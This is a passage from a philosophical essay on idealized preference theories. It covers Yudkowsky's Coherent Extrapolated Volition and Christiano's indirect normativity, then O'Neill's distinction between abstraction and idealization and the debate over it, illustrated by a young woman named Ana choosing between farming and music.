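Yudkowsky gives wishes more weight if people hold them with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, rather than requiring everyone to agree or simply counting votes. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60%. The AI should leave options open where the future depends on choices that humanity hasn't yet made and the AI can't predict.

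Yudkowsky expects some agreement because people often disagree when they have different factual beliefs or have reasoned badly, and knowing more and thinking faster would help with both. He also thinks people's kind wishes are easier to combine than their hateful ones. Two groups that hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who each loved everyone, wanted compatible things. But Ana's father and her teacher could know all the same facts, love her equally, and still disagree about her because they give different weight to a promise and a vocation.

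If wishes fail to cohere, the AI must not force them to. Yudkowsky allows it a limited search for a version of the dynamic that gives a coherent answer. It may vary how far it extrapolates people, and it may try two different orders of evaluation. If neither order works, it should fail, because there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. He is therefore willing to let the AI adjust the order, which is part of the form of deliberation, to get people to agree. He limits the search so that the programmers can't try many procedures until they find one they like. He also suggests that a "Last Judge" check whether the answer makes sense.

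CEV doesn't require all of humanity to share a hidden goal, because it acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This is the usual reply to the objection that no such goal exists. In Arbital's example, an AI finds that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but that their preferences about pizza toppings vary widely. The AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene on toppings. According to Arbital, finding no agreement even about the paperclips would suggest that the programmers had defined extrapolation badly.

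This reply answers the claim that CEV needs a single common purpose. It defends the process less well, because how much people agree depends on how the AI extrapolates them, whose wishes it includes, and how it measures the strength of those wishes. Arbital's own test also relies on a judgment about what people would want, since the programmers would reject a procedure that found no agreement about paperclips. And the reply suits a policy better than a theory of value. An AI can leave Ana to make up her own mind. But if a theory defines her good as whatever she would want after reflection, and different acceptable ways of reflecting lead her to different lives, its defenders must choose one of those ways or conclude that no fact settles which life is better for her.

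People's extrapolated wishes could also agree on something terrible. Arbital considers a case in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily allow people to own artificial beings as slaves. It proposes that the AI also extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to building it, and let them vote for or against the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had power over them. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down safely. Arbital argues that those left out have no fair complaint, because they would have acted unilaterally themselves.

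This is a substantive moral filter on the process, and it develops an exception that Yudkowsky had already made in 2004. He warned then that anyone who tampered with CEV to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it. But he allowed the programmers to stop the AI and, if the original definition failed, to try perhaps two others, including one based on an idealized human with "an initial push toward altruism".

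The rules for combining wishes can matter just as much. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of one such rule. Nick Bostrom had suggested that people who are uncertain between moral theories imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain, and that if bargaining failed, a delegate chosen at random would decide. Suppose that the delegates represent people, that 1% of them want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best world is good. If a random person took charge, the expected result for the rest would be

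0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing at all. The other 99% would therefore do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise to do no harm. No increase in anyone's knowledge or intelligence would remove the problem, because it comes from the rule about what happens when bargaining fails.

### What Yudkowsky said later

Near the end of his 2004 definition of CEV, Yudkowsky calls the essay "already obsolete" and says this took only two days. This retraction is easy to misread, because he kept the basic proposal. He had changed his mind about a narrower point, having confused two jobs that the dynamic might do. It could be a first procedure, used only to find out what humanity wants to put in its place, or a lasting arrangement for people to live under. He now thought that the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to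 the lasting arrangement, since they might make a first procedure too hard to replace. He added that the text was not "too far from the mark", but warned that he might still scrap CEV the following year.

In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says the aim is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and produce the code with the most coherent support among them. This wording is closer to Rawls than the 2004 version. It also makes explicit that humanity may have many possible equilibria and that the AI shouldn't simply pick one.

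Arbital reduces the changes in an individual to three: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater understanding and control of oneself. Considering arguments is part of the form of deliberation, and it needs a rule about which arguments count. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains that some things that would change a person's mind, such as a rotating spiral pattern that "hacks" the brain, are not valid arguments. It distinguishes valid arguments from mere influences by conditions that the person would endorse, so it again leaves part of the choice to her.

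That companion page also turns the proposal about AI into a theory of what is right. Yudkowsky was more reserved about this in the 2004 text, where he says that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to adopt its opinions, although he also says that he would call his own fully extrapolated reply the right answer. According to Arbital, someone who asks what is right is asking for the result of extrapolating the mind she has now. If she took a pill that made her want to murder people, murder would not become right, because "right" as she uses it today refers to the extrapolation of her present mind.

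Arbital compares this to counting apples. People sometimes carry out the counting procedure badly, but their mistakes don't change the number of apples. Similarly, a tired or ignorant person may be wrong about what is right, and reflection can correct her. This gives the theorist a reason to idealize that sounds like the tracking theorist's. But while everyone agrees on what it is to count apples correctly, people don't agree on whether Ana's mind contains the rule that promises outweigh vocations, the opposite rule, or any settled rule at all.

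Arbital's later account is also more cautious about using CEV, which it calls far too difficult for a first advanced AI. It says that even terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden". An AI would have to learn what people meant by them before it could begin.

### Christiano's person with a computer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to avoid such terms. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes up Nick Bostrom's name for the strategy of specifying a way to find an AI's goal instead of specifying the goal. His version has the following steps:

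1. Record how a particular person responds to what she sees and hears, and define a model of her as the simplest one that fits the record.
2. Imagine the modelled person in a hypothetical environment with a very powerful computer and as much time as she needs.
3. Let her think, investigate and use the computer until she specifies what the AI should value.
4. Define the AI's goal as whatever she specifies.

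The AI would estimate the result of the second and third steps and act on its estimate, so nobody has to run them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define precisely and very hard to calculate. Christiano says the proposal isn't an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claims only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

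Christiano mostly idealizes the person's conditions and leaves the rest to her. The modelled person starts with her ordinary memory and imagination, and Christiano gives her time, equipment and freedom from interruption. Yudkowsky stipulates from the beginning that people think smarter, whereas Christiano's person can decide whether to become smarter. If she does, she can make a small change, examine the result, and only then make another.

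But some of her new conditions would be hard to separate from new capacities. A computer is a tool, like the pencil and paper Ana might use to compare the farm's accounts, but one that could answer almost any question would give her powers no human has ever had, even if her brain stayed the same. Time causes a similar difficulty. No one has thought about a problem for a thousand years, and an ordinary mind might forget its early conclusions or become strange in isolation. To prevent this, the designer would have to change her capacities or give her some way to start afresh.

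The model may also be wrong about her. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be inaccurate. A small error might not matter over an afternoon, but it could matter a great deal if the model had to predict centuries of thought in circumstances the original recording never covered.

Christiano's proposal also fixes several features of the deliberation. The person begins from her state of mind when the recording was made, she begins alone, and what she finally specifies counts even if her earlier self would have rejected it. She may choose her own weighing rules and decide when to stop, but by then her conclusions may already depend on what she happened to study early. Most importantly, the designer has chosen her. CEV includes everyone alive, so its result depends heavily on its rules for combining people's wishes. The basic version of Christiano's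 proposal needs no such rules, because only one person's verdict counts.

### Many copies of one person

A designer might start with many copies of the same person, who debate and then vote, in the hope of reducing the risk that one line of thought goes wrong. The modelled person could also set up such a group herself, using her computer. The copies would begin with identical values but might soon disagree if they studied different things.

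Suppose that 100 copies of Ana consider three lives: the conservatory, the farm, and a job teaching music in the town where her parents live, which would mean breaking her promise about the farm. After a long debate they rank them as follows:

| Copies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Conservatory | Teaching | Farm |
| 35 | Farm | Teaching | Conservatory |
| 25 | Teaching | Farm | Conservatory |

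If the life with the most first choices wins, Ana goes to the conservatory. If the two leading options go to a second vote, the farm wins by 60 to 40, because the copies who wanted to teach prefer it to the conservatory. If the winner must beat each of the others in a direct comparison, teaching wins, because it beats the conservatory by 60 to 40 and the farm by 65 to 35. In all three cases, the copies are as well informed and as clever as before, and Ana's original values are the same.

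The designer must also decide whether copies that have changed themselves keep their votes, and whether copies may make further copies, which could let a minority turn itself into a majority before the vote. Someone has to choose which options go on the ballot, the order in which the copies speak, and how long they debate. The copies could choose the voting rule themselves, but they would need some rule for making that choice. Agreement among the copies would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers, because the copies all start with Ana's blind spots.

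## Onora O'Neill on abstraction and idealization

Firth's observer, Railton's adviser and the extrapolated people of CEV all have powers that no human has. Theorists describe them to learn something about people like Ana, so we need to know when an argument about one kind of reasoner also holds for another. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher who wrote her doctoral thesis under Rawls, answers this question in her work on justice. She doesn't claim to say what is good for a particular person, but her answer applies to any argument that starts from a description of a reasoner.

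O'Neill distinguishes abstraction from idealization, two ways in which a description can differ from the person it describes. She introduced the distinction in a 1987 essay, *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics*, and used it again in her 1988 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. The Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015) reprints the address with a reply by Connie Rosati.

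### Leaving things out and adding false ones

To abstract is to leave something out. A full description of Ana would mention that she is a daughter, that she is a musician and that she can reason. Someone who describes her only as a person who can reason has left out the rest without denying any of it. In O'Neill's words, abstract reasoning "hinges nothing" on whether the omitted predicates are true. (A predicate is anything that a description ascribes to a thing, such as being a musician.)

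For O'Neill, to idealize something is to ascribe to it a predicate that is false of it. "Ana reasons without error" idealizes Ana, because she makes mistakes like everyone else. Favara, in *Abstraction and Idealization*, points out that a theorist can idealize people by inventing a feature that no human has, such as perfect rationality, or by ascribing to everyone a feature that only some people have, such as an IQ of 200.

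Theorists sometimes defend idealizations as simplifications. O'Neill accepts that a theory may simplify by leaving things out or by smoothing over variations. For example, we might say that a farm earns the same amount every year, although its income rises and falls a little. But if a predicate isn't even approximately true of people, she doesn't think that ascribing it to them simplifies anything.

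### What follows about Ana

We can put the difference in symbols. Let *a* be Ana, and let F, G and H be predicates that are all true of her. An abstract description keeps F and G and drops H. Suppose a theorist shows that everything that is both F and G is also C:

> ∀x((Fx ∧ Gx) → Cx)

Ana is F and G, so she is C, and her also being H does not change this. According to Favara, this is why O'Neill regards abstract reasoning as truth-preserving.

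Now let K be a predicate that is false of Ana, and suppose the theorist shows only this:

> ∀x((Fx ∧ Kx) → Cx)

Ana is F but not K, so nothing follows about whether she is C. O'Neill (1989) writes in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* that reasoning "simply does not apply" to people who lack the predicates it relies on.

Ana can reason, but she sometimes makes mistakes. Anyone who can reason can consider an objection to her own plans, so Ana can too, however many mistakes she makes in doing so. Anyone who reasons without error and has the farm's accounts will work out correctly whether the farm makes a profit. Ana has the accounts, but because she doesn't reason without error, we can't infer whether she got the answer right. If her father tells her that she saw the figures and must have known what she was promising, he is falsely assuming that she reasons without error.

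People can easily confuse the two predicates, because a description that doesn't mention Ana's mistakes can look like a description of someone who makes none. A theorist may begin by saying that Ana can reason and later take a step that is justified only if she never makes mistakes. O'Neill calls this "idealization masquerading as abstraction". The opening description may be true, so a critic has to check which predicates the rest of the argument uses.

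To reach a conclusion about Ana from an idealized description, the theorist needs a further premise. He might add that K makes no difference, so that everything that is F is C, but then he could have left K out and used an abstract argument. Extrapolated-preference accounts instead add the premise that what the idealized reasoner would want determines what is valuable for the actual person. We will call this the "bridge premise". It doesn't imply that Ana wants what the idealized reasoner wants, and it needs its own defence.

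Another problem arises if nobody reasons without error. In standard logic, "everyone who reasons without error prefers farming to music" and "everyone who reasons without error prefers music to farming" are then both true, because neither has a counterexample. Theorists avoid this by asking what such a person *would* prefer, which makes their claim about a hypothetical reasoner.

### Why O'Neill accepts abstraction

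Critics of liberal theories of justice often say that they are too abstract. O'Neill mentions Edmund Burke, who objected that the Rights of Man were quite different from the traditional rights of Englishmen, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued that an emphasis on justice leaves out care for particular people. O'Neill thinks such critics have often noticed a real fault but misnamed it. In *Justice, gender and international boundaries* (1993), a later version of her 1989 paper, she blames "fictitious premisses".

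O'Neill doesn't think abstraction can be the fault, because even the most detailed description leaves something out. People admire physicists and lawyers for reasoning very abstractly. A principle that covers many different people has to omit most of what distinguishes them. A rule about promises that mentioned farms and conservatories would apply to hardly anyone but Ana.

An abstract principle also doesn't require people to treat everyone alike. "Keep the promises you made freely" may bind one daughter but not another whose parents got her promise by threatening to throw her out. Someone still has to judge whether each promise was free, and O'Neill says that every principle, however specific, requires this kind of judgment.

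According to Favara, O'Neill allows idealization in scientific explanations, which may assume frictionless motion or a perfect vacuum, and accepts that models of rational choice have taught economists something about human behaviour. A physicist who assumes that there is no air can calculate that a stone dropped from 20 metres will land after about two seconds. She can then time the fall to see how much the false assumption matters. If she drops a feather, it will matter a great deal, and she can add air resistance to her calculation.

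Favara thinks O'Neill excludes idealization from practical reasoning because people use such reasoning to decide what to do. Ana can't act on advice that only a faultless reasoner could follow. It may also be harder in practical reasoning than in physics to notice that a false assumption has caused trouble. When a feather falls more slowly than predicted, a physicist corrects her calculation. But when people don't behave like the agents in a theory of justice, a theorist can blame the people instead of correcting the theory. O'Neill says that those who don't match the ideal are then "seen as defective or inadequate".

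### Whom an idealized agent favours

Nobody is a fully informed and independent chooser, but some people come closer than others. O'Neill's main example is "impoverished providers", her term for poor women in poor economies who depend on others while still more vulnerable people depend on them. A woman who must borrow again to survive can't argue about the price her creditor offers for her crop. A theory that assumes independent bargainers will treat her agreement as evidence that the deal is fair, which favours the creditor even though the theory's principles mention neither creditors nor debtors.

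O'Neill compares this to deciding whether a patient had consented to treatment by asking what an ideally rational patient could have understood, which we would think absurd. She finds the same mistake in discussions of international justice, which often treat states as fully sovereign and independent of one another, although even superpowers have limited power.

In *On Onora O'Neill's Critique of Rawls, and on Rawls' non-Kantianism*, Marey (2021) explains how the philosopher Charles Mills developed O'Neill's criticism. Mills lists assumptions he finds in idealized theories of justice, including exaggerated human capacities, ideal institutions, full compliance with the rules and silence about oppression. He argues that theorists who start from these assumptions marginalize actual injustice, because they tend to treat it as a mere deviation from the ideal.

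Idealization can bias an account of one person's good in the same way. Suppose a theorist stipulates that an ideal reasoner forms her desires independently of everyone else's. Ana wants to live near her parents partly because they want her nearby. Her idealized self would lose some of that desire and so be more likely to choose the conservatory. The stipulation therefore favours a life in music over one in farming, though the theorist has said nothing about either.

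### Rawls's independent choosers

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, their talents or what they value in life. He presents this as abstraction, since it only restricts what they know. O'Neill grants that it looks that way at first. But Rawls then has to tell the choosers more about themselves:

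1. People who don't know what they want can't choose the means to it. Rawls therefore lets them know that they want certain "primary goods": rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth.
2. He makes them mutually disinterested, which keeps altruism, envy and malice from affecting the choice.
3. This gives them no reason to care what happens after their own deaths, so he suggests thinking of them as heads or representatives of families, who care at least about their immediate descendants.

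O'Neill identifies the choosers' mutual independence as the false predicate. Actual people have desires about one another's desires, as Ana's father does when he wants her to want the farm. A theorist could abstract from such desires by giving an argument that works whether or not people have them. Rawls instead assumes that his choosers lack them, and derives his principles from what those choosers would choose. O'Neill says that this independence is false of all human beings, and that assuming it is as much an idealization as assuming universal altruism would be.

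O'Neill has a further objection to Rawls's heads of families. By letting one member of a family choose for the rest, Rawls already assumes that some form of family is just and that its members' interests coincide. But a wife may have good reason to complain about what her husband chooses for her. O'Neill says that Rawls's assumption "buries the question of gender justice rather than resolving it".

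By 1980 Rawls was openly relying on an ideal of the person as someone able to develop a sense of justice and a conception of the good. O'Neill no longer accuses him of concealing the ideal, but asks why anyone should accept it. In 1985 Rawls answered that it is an ideal of citizens in modern democracies. O'Neill thinks this leaves him with no justification to offer people who don't share it. Rosati defends Rawls against part of the criticism by comparing his choosers to Railton's adviser, since both choose for people who are less than ideal.

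### Principles that finite reasoners can follow

O'Neill still shares Rawls's aim of deriving principles of justice from weak assumptions about people and their reasoning. In *Constructivism in ethics*, O'Neill (1998) includes "a slender account of action and reason" among the materials that a theory with this aim may use. She begins with a plurality of agents who can affect one another and are "neither ideally rational nor ideally independent". They depend on each other in different ways and to different degrees.

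O'Neill's only assumptions about the agents' rationality are that each can understand and follow some form of social life and is committed to seeking some means to whatever ends they have. She doesn't assume that they seek the most efficient means, because that would require a way to divide actions into options and measure each option's benefits and drawbacks.

We can't tell from a description this thin which principles the agents would choose. O'Neill accepts this and asks which principles they *could* all live by. In her theory, a principle of justice has to be one that everyone could adopt, whatever their particular abilities and ties. Jaggar describes a related concern of O'Neill's as "followability" in practical reasoning. Extrapolated-preference accounts can't switch from "would" to "could" in this way, since they are theories about what someone would want.

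O'Neill's test rules out a principle of deceiving others. If everyone adopted it, nobody would trust anybody, and without trust all attempts at deception would fail, so some people can live by deception only because others don't. She rejects coercion and violence for a slightly different reason. People who act on these principles destroy or weaken their victims' ability to act, at least for a time, so the victims can't act on the same principles meanwhile. Justice therefore requires people to reject deception, coercion and violence. O'Neill allows that there may be other principles of justice and doubts that it makes sense to speak of a complete set.

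O'Neill derives duties before rights. Rights have to be compatible with one another, and there are many compatible sets. O'Neill says that a theorist can't choose the set that gives everyone the most liberty, because liberty has no measure. Duties avoid this difficulty because a theorist can test each principle separately. Her later paper *'What Ought We Do?' And Other Questions* (O'Neill 2020) also contrasts the more common focus on what people are entitled to with reasoning that begins from an agent's question about what to do.

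To apply her principles, O'Neill asks whether the people an arrangement affects could have refused or renegotiated it. Suppose that at seventeen Ana promised to run the farm, when her parents paid for everything and had threatened to stop. She was in no position to refuse. It doesn't matter that a fearless and self-supporting Ana could have refused, because the actual Ana faced the threat. O'Neill concludes that justice demands more of people when they deal with the weak than when they deal with the strong.

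### Does minimal rationality idealize?

O'Neill's account idealizes, by her own definition, if it is false of the people it covers. Newborn babies can't follow any form of social life, and some people with advanced dementia no longer can. Many healthy adults also neglect their ends. A man may spend years wanting to see a doctor without taking any step towards making an appointment.

O'Neill can answer the objection about the man fairly easily. She describes him as committed to seeking some means, and people can fail to act on their commitments. On this reading her account can be true of him, as long as no later step in her argument assumes that he always acts on his commitments. Otherwise she would be making the same mistake as someone who infers from Ana's ability to reason that she reasons without error.

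O'Neill could say that her account covers only agents, and so doesn't apply to babies. That would keep it true, but it would leave out some human beings, and she criticizes other theories for excluding people. In her Aristotelian Society address, she says we can't exclude people we interact with and whose rationality we rely on. For example, a man who expects his wife to run a household and negotiate with tradesmen can't deny that she is a rational agent. But nobody relies on a baby's rationality in that way. Adults surely have duties to babies, and to explain those duties O'Neill needs more than a test of what all agents could adopt.

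Rosati doubts that minimal rationality is enough even for adults. Minimally rational people might share principles that harm them because they don't see what the principles imply, choose bad means to their ends, or have self-destructive ends. When O'Neill says that victims "cannot" share a principle, she might mean that their sharing it would be contradictory, but Rosati thinks this would rule out very little. If O'Neill means that victims could not rationally share it, Rosati thinks the victims would have to be more rational than O'Neill assumes.

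O'Neill could reply that she has a practical impossibility in mind. A man whom others have locked in a cellar can't coerce anyone, however well he reasons. This reply doesn't idealize him, but it doesn't show that he can't hold a principle of coercion. Honesty can be a woman's principle even while she is asleep and can't act on it. O'Neill would have to add that the victim's case is different because the coercion itself makes him unable to act. Even then, a servant whose master bullies him in the morning can bully the kitchen boy in the afternoon. Each of them can hold a principle of coercion, though they can't all act on it at once. So O'Neill can avoid idealizing her agents here, but she has to explain why a principle must be one that everybody could act on at the same time.

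### Nussbaum's complaint

Martha Nussbaum agrees with O'Neill that theorists should avoid idealization. But according to Favara, Nussbaum thinks O'Neill's account of people is too thin to make sense of ethical life or deal with real conflicts of values. She would start from human functioning and ask which aspects of life people think so important that a life without them would not be fully human.

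Ana's difficulty illustrates the complaint. O'Neill's account describes her as someone who lives among others, has ends and is committed to seeking some means to them. It says nothing about the importance of family ties or creative work, so it doesn't help her decide what she would lose by giving up either. A theorist who followed Nussbaum could at least ask whether each of her possible lives has room for the things people generally find essential.

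O'Neill can reply that people consider more detail when they apply her theory. Her principles don't mention Ana's parents or her lack of money, but anyone who asks whether Ana could have refused the promise has to consider both. O'Neill can also ask Nussbaum to defend each addition to the account. In *Practical reason*, the second chapter of *Towards Justice and Virtue*, O'Neill (1996) describes insisting on true premises as "a reputable enough move" and suggests first discarding claims that look implausible. If Nussbaum's account implied that no life without close family ties was fully human, it would count a contented hermit's life as deficient. Nussbaum would need to show that the hermit's life really was deficient, and that her account had not simply turned most people's ideas of a good life into a standard for everyone.

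This is a reasonable defence of a theory of justice, which needn't settle every conflict of values. It won't satisfy someone who wants to know which life is better for Ana. If she made the promise sincerely, she can go home or go abroad without deceiving, coercing or physically harming anyone, so O'Neill's principles don't determine which she should do. Rosati concludes that we can't get sufficiently definite answers without idealization. She thinks we need to know what vulnerable people would accept or resist if they saw their situation correctly. O'Neill doesn't need to imagine an improved Ana to ask whether the actual Ana was able to refuse her parents. But even if Ana learned that she had been free to refuse, she would still have to choose between the farm and the conservatory.

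## Whether idealization really differs from abstraction

O'Neill can recommend abstraction while rejecting idealization only if leaving a predicate out of a description differs from denying that it applies. Some philosophers deny the difference, and others accept it but doubt that it helps anyone build a theory.

### Omitting and denying

Holly Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Ideal Theory*, calls the distance between abstraction and idealization "flimsy at best", because we can redescribe bracketing a predicate as asserting that it is absent. Suppose a theorist describes Ana as someone who can reason, and doesn't mention that she is a musician. On Lawford-Smith's redescription, he has described someone who can reason and is not a musician. That is false of Ana, so he has idealized her.

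Simon Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, rejects this argument because it contradicts O'Neill's remarks on bracketing. When O'Neill brackets a predicate, she reasons in a way that works whether or not the predicate is true. A theorist who brackets Ana's music in this sense hasn't denied that Ana is a musician. Hope's reply shows that Lawford-Smith has changed O'Neill's meaning, but it leaves open how often theorists manage to bracket as O'Neill recommends.

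Favara explains that the redescription confuses generalization with identification. Someone who says that human beings are x and y might mean that x and y define a human being (identification), or only that human beings have both properties (generalization). If abstraction were identification, the objection would succeed, because leaving out a further property z would amount to denying it. But an abstract description generalizes, so it covers more things than the detailed one. "Someone who can reason" covers musicians, farmers and dentists, while "someone who can reason and is not a musician" covers fewer people and excludes Ana. Since the two descriptions apply to different people, they can't mean the same thing.

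Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about models. Steffen Ducheyne proposed in 2007 that a scientist abstracts from a property if her model omits it, and idealizes it if her model replaces it with a different property that the real system lacks. For example, a model of a planet abstracts from the planet's temperature if it leaves the temperature out, and idealizes it if it includes the wrong one. Nicholaos Jones (2008), in *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, shows that this contrast requires that a model can omit a property without including its opposite. Otherwise, if an object's temperature is 300 kelvin, a model that left this out would include the property of not being at 300 kelvin, which the object doesn't have. Every abstraction would then be an idealization.

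Jones thinks ordinary speech makes the assumption tempting, because "the cat does not have a full-length tail" sounds much like "the cat has a tail that is not full-length". One could resist it by adopting David Armstrong's view that a property must be able to play some causal role, which implies that there are no negative properties for an omission to introduce. O'Neill doesn't need a claim this strong, because even if not being a musician is a property, someone can describe Ana without mentioning either that property or its opposite.

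A description can leave open whether someone cares about music, but anyone we imagine in enough detail to ask what she would choose either cares about it or doesn't. Extrapolated-preference theorists ask what such a person would choose, so at some point they must fill in what their descriptions leave open. Firth does so with an ordinary human psychology and Campbell with a minimal one. A theorist who doesn't say how he fills the gaps may have denied a predicate he thinks he only left out. Lawford-Smith's redescription is wrong about abstraction in general, but it fits a theorist who has done this.

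### Suppositions that nobody asserts

Lawford-Smith has a better argument that doesn't need the redescription. She reads Rawls's thought experiment as a counterfactual conditional, on which citizens would have chosen certain principles of justice if they had not been envious, irrational or fond of risk. Someone who asserts this conditional doesn't assert that citizens actually lack these traits. Lawford-Smith concludes that Rawls makes no idealized assumption about citizens, and that his claim is true or false of citizens as they actually are.

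Lawford-Smith compares it with the claim that if orchestras had hidden the players from the selectors at auditions before 1970, the best orchestras of that time would have had a higher proportion of women. They didn't hide them, but the conditional is very likely true, because the proportion rose a great deal once blind auditions began. She thinks it follows from the conditional's truth that we should support blind auditions.

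Extrapolated-preference accounts already have this form. "Ana would want X after idealization I" ascribes a disposition to the actual Ana, much as "this glass would break if dropped" ascribes one to a glass on the shelf. If she has the disposition, the theorist has said nothing false about her. Some philosophers of science defend idealized laws in a similar way. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, points out that Newton's first law describes bodies subject to no external forces, though there are probably no such bodies. Nicholaos Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, holds that idealizing conditions help fix a law's content, so they don't make it false. The ideal gas law, for example, is exactly true of gases made of point masses that don't interact.

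But we can't apply a law about point masses to the air in a tyre until someone shows that the air behaves in nearly the same way. Likewise, we can't infer what is good for the actual Ana from a true counterfactual about an improved Ana without the bridge premise. The orchestra example makes that step look easier than it is. We readily conclude that orchestras should use screens because we think some people play better than others, and that selectors hear the difference better when they can't see who is playing. A tracking theorist reasons this way, but a constitutive theorist can't defend an idealization of Ana in the same way.

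Lawford-Smith claims only that such counterfactuals have "some normative force". Instead of objecting that people aren't like Rawls's choosers, she wants critics to ask whether the counterfactual is true, what it recommends, and whether we could get from our world to the one it recommends. O'Neill can accept all of this, because she objected to Rawls's step from the counterfactual to the recommendation. She argued that he derived principles for dependent people from what independent people would choose.

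The word "would" also causes trouble for abstraction. Adding a further predicate never spoils a deduction of the kind O'Neill has in mind, but adding a further supposition can spoil a counterfactual:

> p □→ q does not imply (p ∧ r) □→ q

Suppose Ana would choose the conservatory if she had a free month to think, but not if she had a free month and her father fell ill. Suppose also that he is in fact ill, and a theorist predicts her choice from a description that leaves out his health. The prediction could be wrong even though everything in the description is true. O'Neill's claim that abstract reasoning preserves truth holds for deductions from a description, but not for every prediction of what the person described would want.

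### Descriptions and their purposes

Favara accepts that abstraction and idealization differ, but she objects that the difference gives a theorist almost no guidance. There are endless true descriptions of any person, so telling theorists to avoid false ones leaves nearly everything undecided. The average height of adults, for example, is a fact about people, but it makes no sense to include it in a theory of justice. Favara borrows Amartya Sen's contrast between a "description of a thing" and a "good description to give". A good description selects the facts that matter for some purpose, so she wants theorists to ask whether a description is appropriate as well as true. These two questions give four kinds of description, which we can illustrate with Ana.

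| | Appropriate to the purpose | Inappropriate to the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| True (abstraction) | "Ana was seventeen and dependent on her parents", when we ask whether she promised freely | "Ana is taller than her father", when we ask the same question |
| False (idealization) | "The conservatory is next door to the farm", when we ask why her commitments conflict | "Ana has no ties to her parents", when we ask where she should live |

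Favara thinks that if a description is inappropriate, even if it is true, the theorist must revise or reject the theory. She concludes that O'Neill's rule is unnecessary as well as insufficient, since anyone who asks whether a premise suits its purpose will have to ask whether it matters that the premise is false.

That last claim seems hasty. People often notice that a description is false before they have worked out what it is for, and O'Neill's rule then gives them a reason to check it for problems. But Favara is right that O'Neill can exclude false premises altogether only if they serve no purpose in practical reasoning besides guiding action.

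In *What's Ideal about Ideal Theory?*, Zofia Stemplowska (2008) defends theories that offer no immediate solution to any problem a society faces and rejects the view that ideal and non-ideal theories are rivals. According to Favara, Stemplowska identifies two uses for false assumptions. They can show how far a real constraint shapes our idea of justice, since we might think justice required something else if human nature were easier to change. They can also clarify how two principles are related.

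Describing the conservatory as next door to the farm does both for Ana. She can ask whether she would still feel torn if she could study and farm at once. If not, her vocation and her promise conflict only because of the distance. If she would, perhaps because she thinks the farm deserves her whole attention, then moving the conservatory wouldn't help. She might also imagine that her parents had forgotten the promise, to see whether she cares about keeping it or only about not disappointing them. Ana doesn't have to believe any of this to learn which features of her situation her judgment depends on. To decide what to do, she must then take the distance and her parents' memory of the promise into account again.

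Putting the facts back can be easy or hard. In *On the Apparent Paradox of Ideal Theory*, Laura Valentini (2009) describes idealized assumptions as making social reality appear "simpler and better" than it is. As Lawford-Smith reports, Valentini accepts false assumptions about background conditions if a theorist can restore the truth later, but not false assumptions about the people or societies that the theory is about. Lawford-Smith replies that Galileo's frictionless plane idealizes its own subject, and that this does no harm because a physicist can add the friction afterwards. She thinks we can treat perfectly rational agents similarly, by estimating how far real people are from perfect rationality and holding them to a relaxed standard. In *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization*, Jenann Ismael (2016) gives a related account of why Rawls assumes that everyone complies with the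 principles of justice. The assumption is meant to clarify what justice looks like when people act as they should, and Rawls leaves the question of how to respond when they don't to another part of the theory.

Lawford-Smith admits that some ideals are hard to relax in this way. An ideal reasoner, for example, might be able to carry out infinitely many steps of logic. Someone who can manage ten steps and someone who can manage a million are both infinitely far from that ideal, so it is unclear what a relaxed version would require of either. She also admits that she has no formal method for relaxing a standard. A physicist can account for friction with a term in the equation for a sliding block, but no equation for Ana's choice has a term for forgetfulness.

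Getting closer to an ideal can also make things worse. If the enraged squash player walks across the court, as his ideal self would, he ends up hitting his opponent. This is an example of the problem of the second best in economics: when one requirement of an ideal isn't met, it may be better not to meet some of the others. Lawford-Smith answers that a standard can be relaxed if there are several ways to relax it. That is true, but someone still has to choose among them, and the ideal alone doesn't determine the choice.

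### What critics of ideal theory have made of the distinction

The everyday meaning of "ideal" makes O'Neill's terms easy to misunderstand. Hope blames much of the confusion on a well-known paper by Henry Shue, *Torture in Dreamland* (2006). According to Hope, Shue credits O'Neill with the distinction but says that idealization adds something positive to an example, while abstraction removes something negative. On this reading, a theorist would idealize a torturer by making him scrupulous and abstract by leaving out his cruelty.

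Hope calls the reading nonsensical as well as mistaken. He asks us to imagine a theorist who stipulates a world without slavery. She adds something positive, more freedom, and deletes something negative, domination, in a single step, so Shue's test can't classify it. O'Neill's own test can, because the theorist idealizes if she claims that the actual world contains no slavery, and abstracts if she doesn't mention slavery and nothing in her argument depends on it. Whether slavery is good or bad doesn't affect the classification. By the same test, someone who describes a generous creditor as ruthless idealizes him, though the description makes him seem worse than he is.

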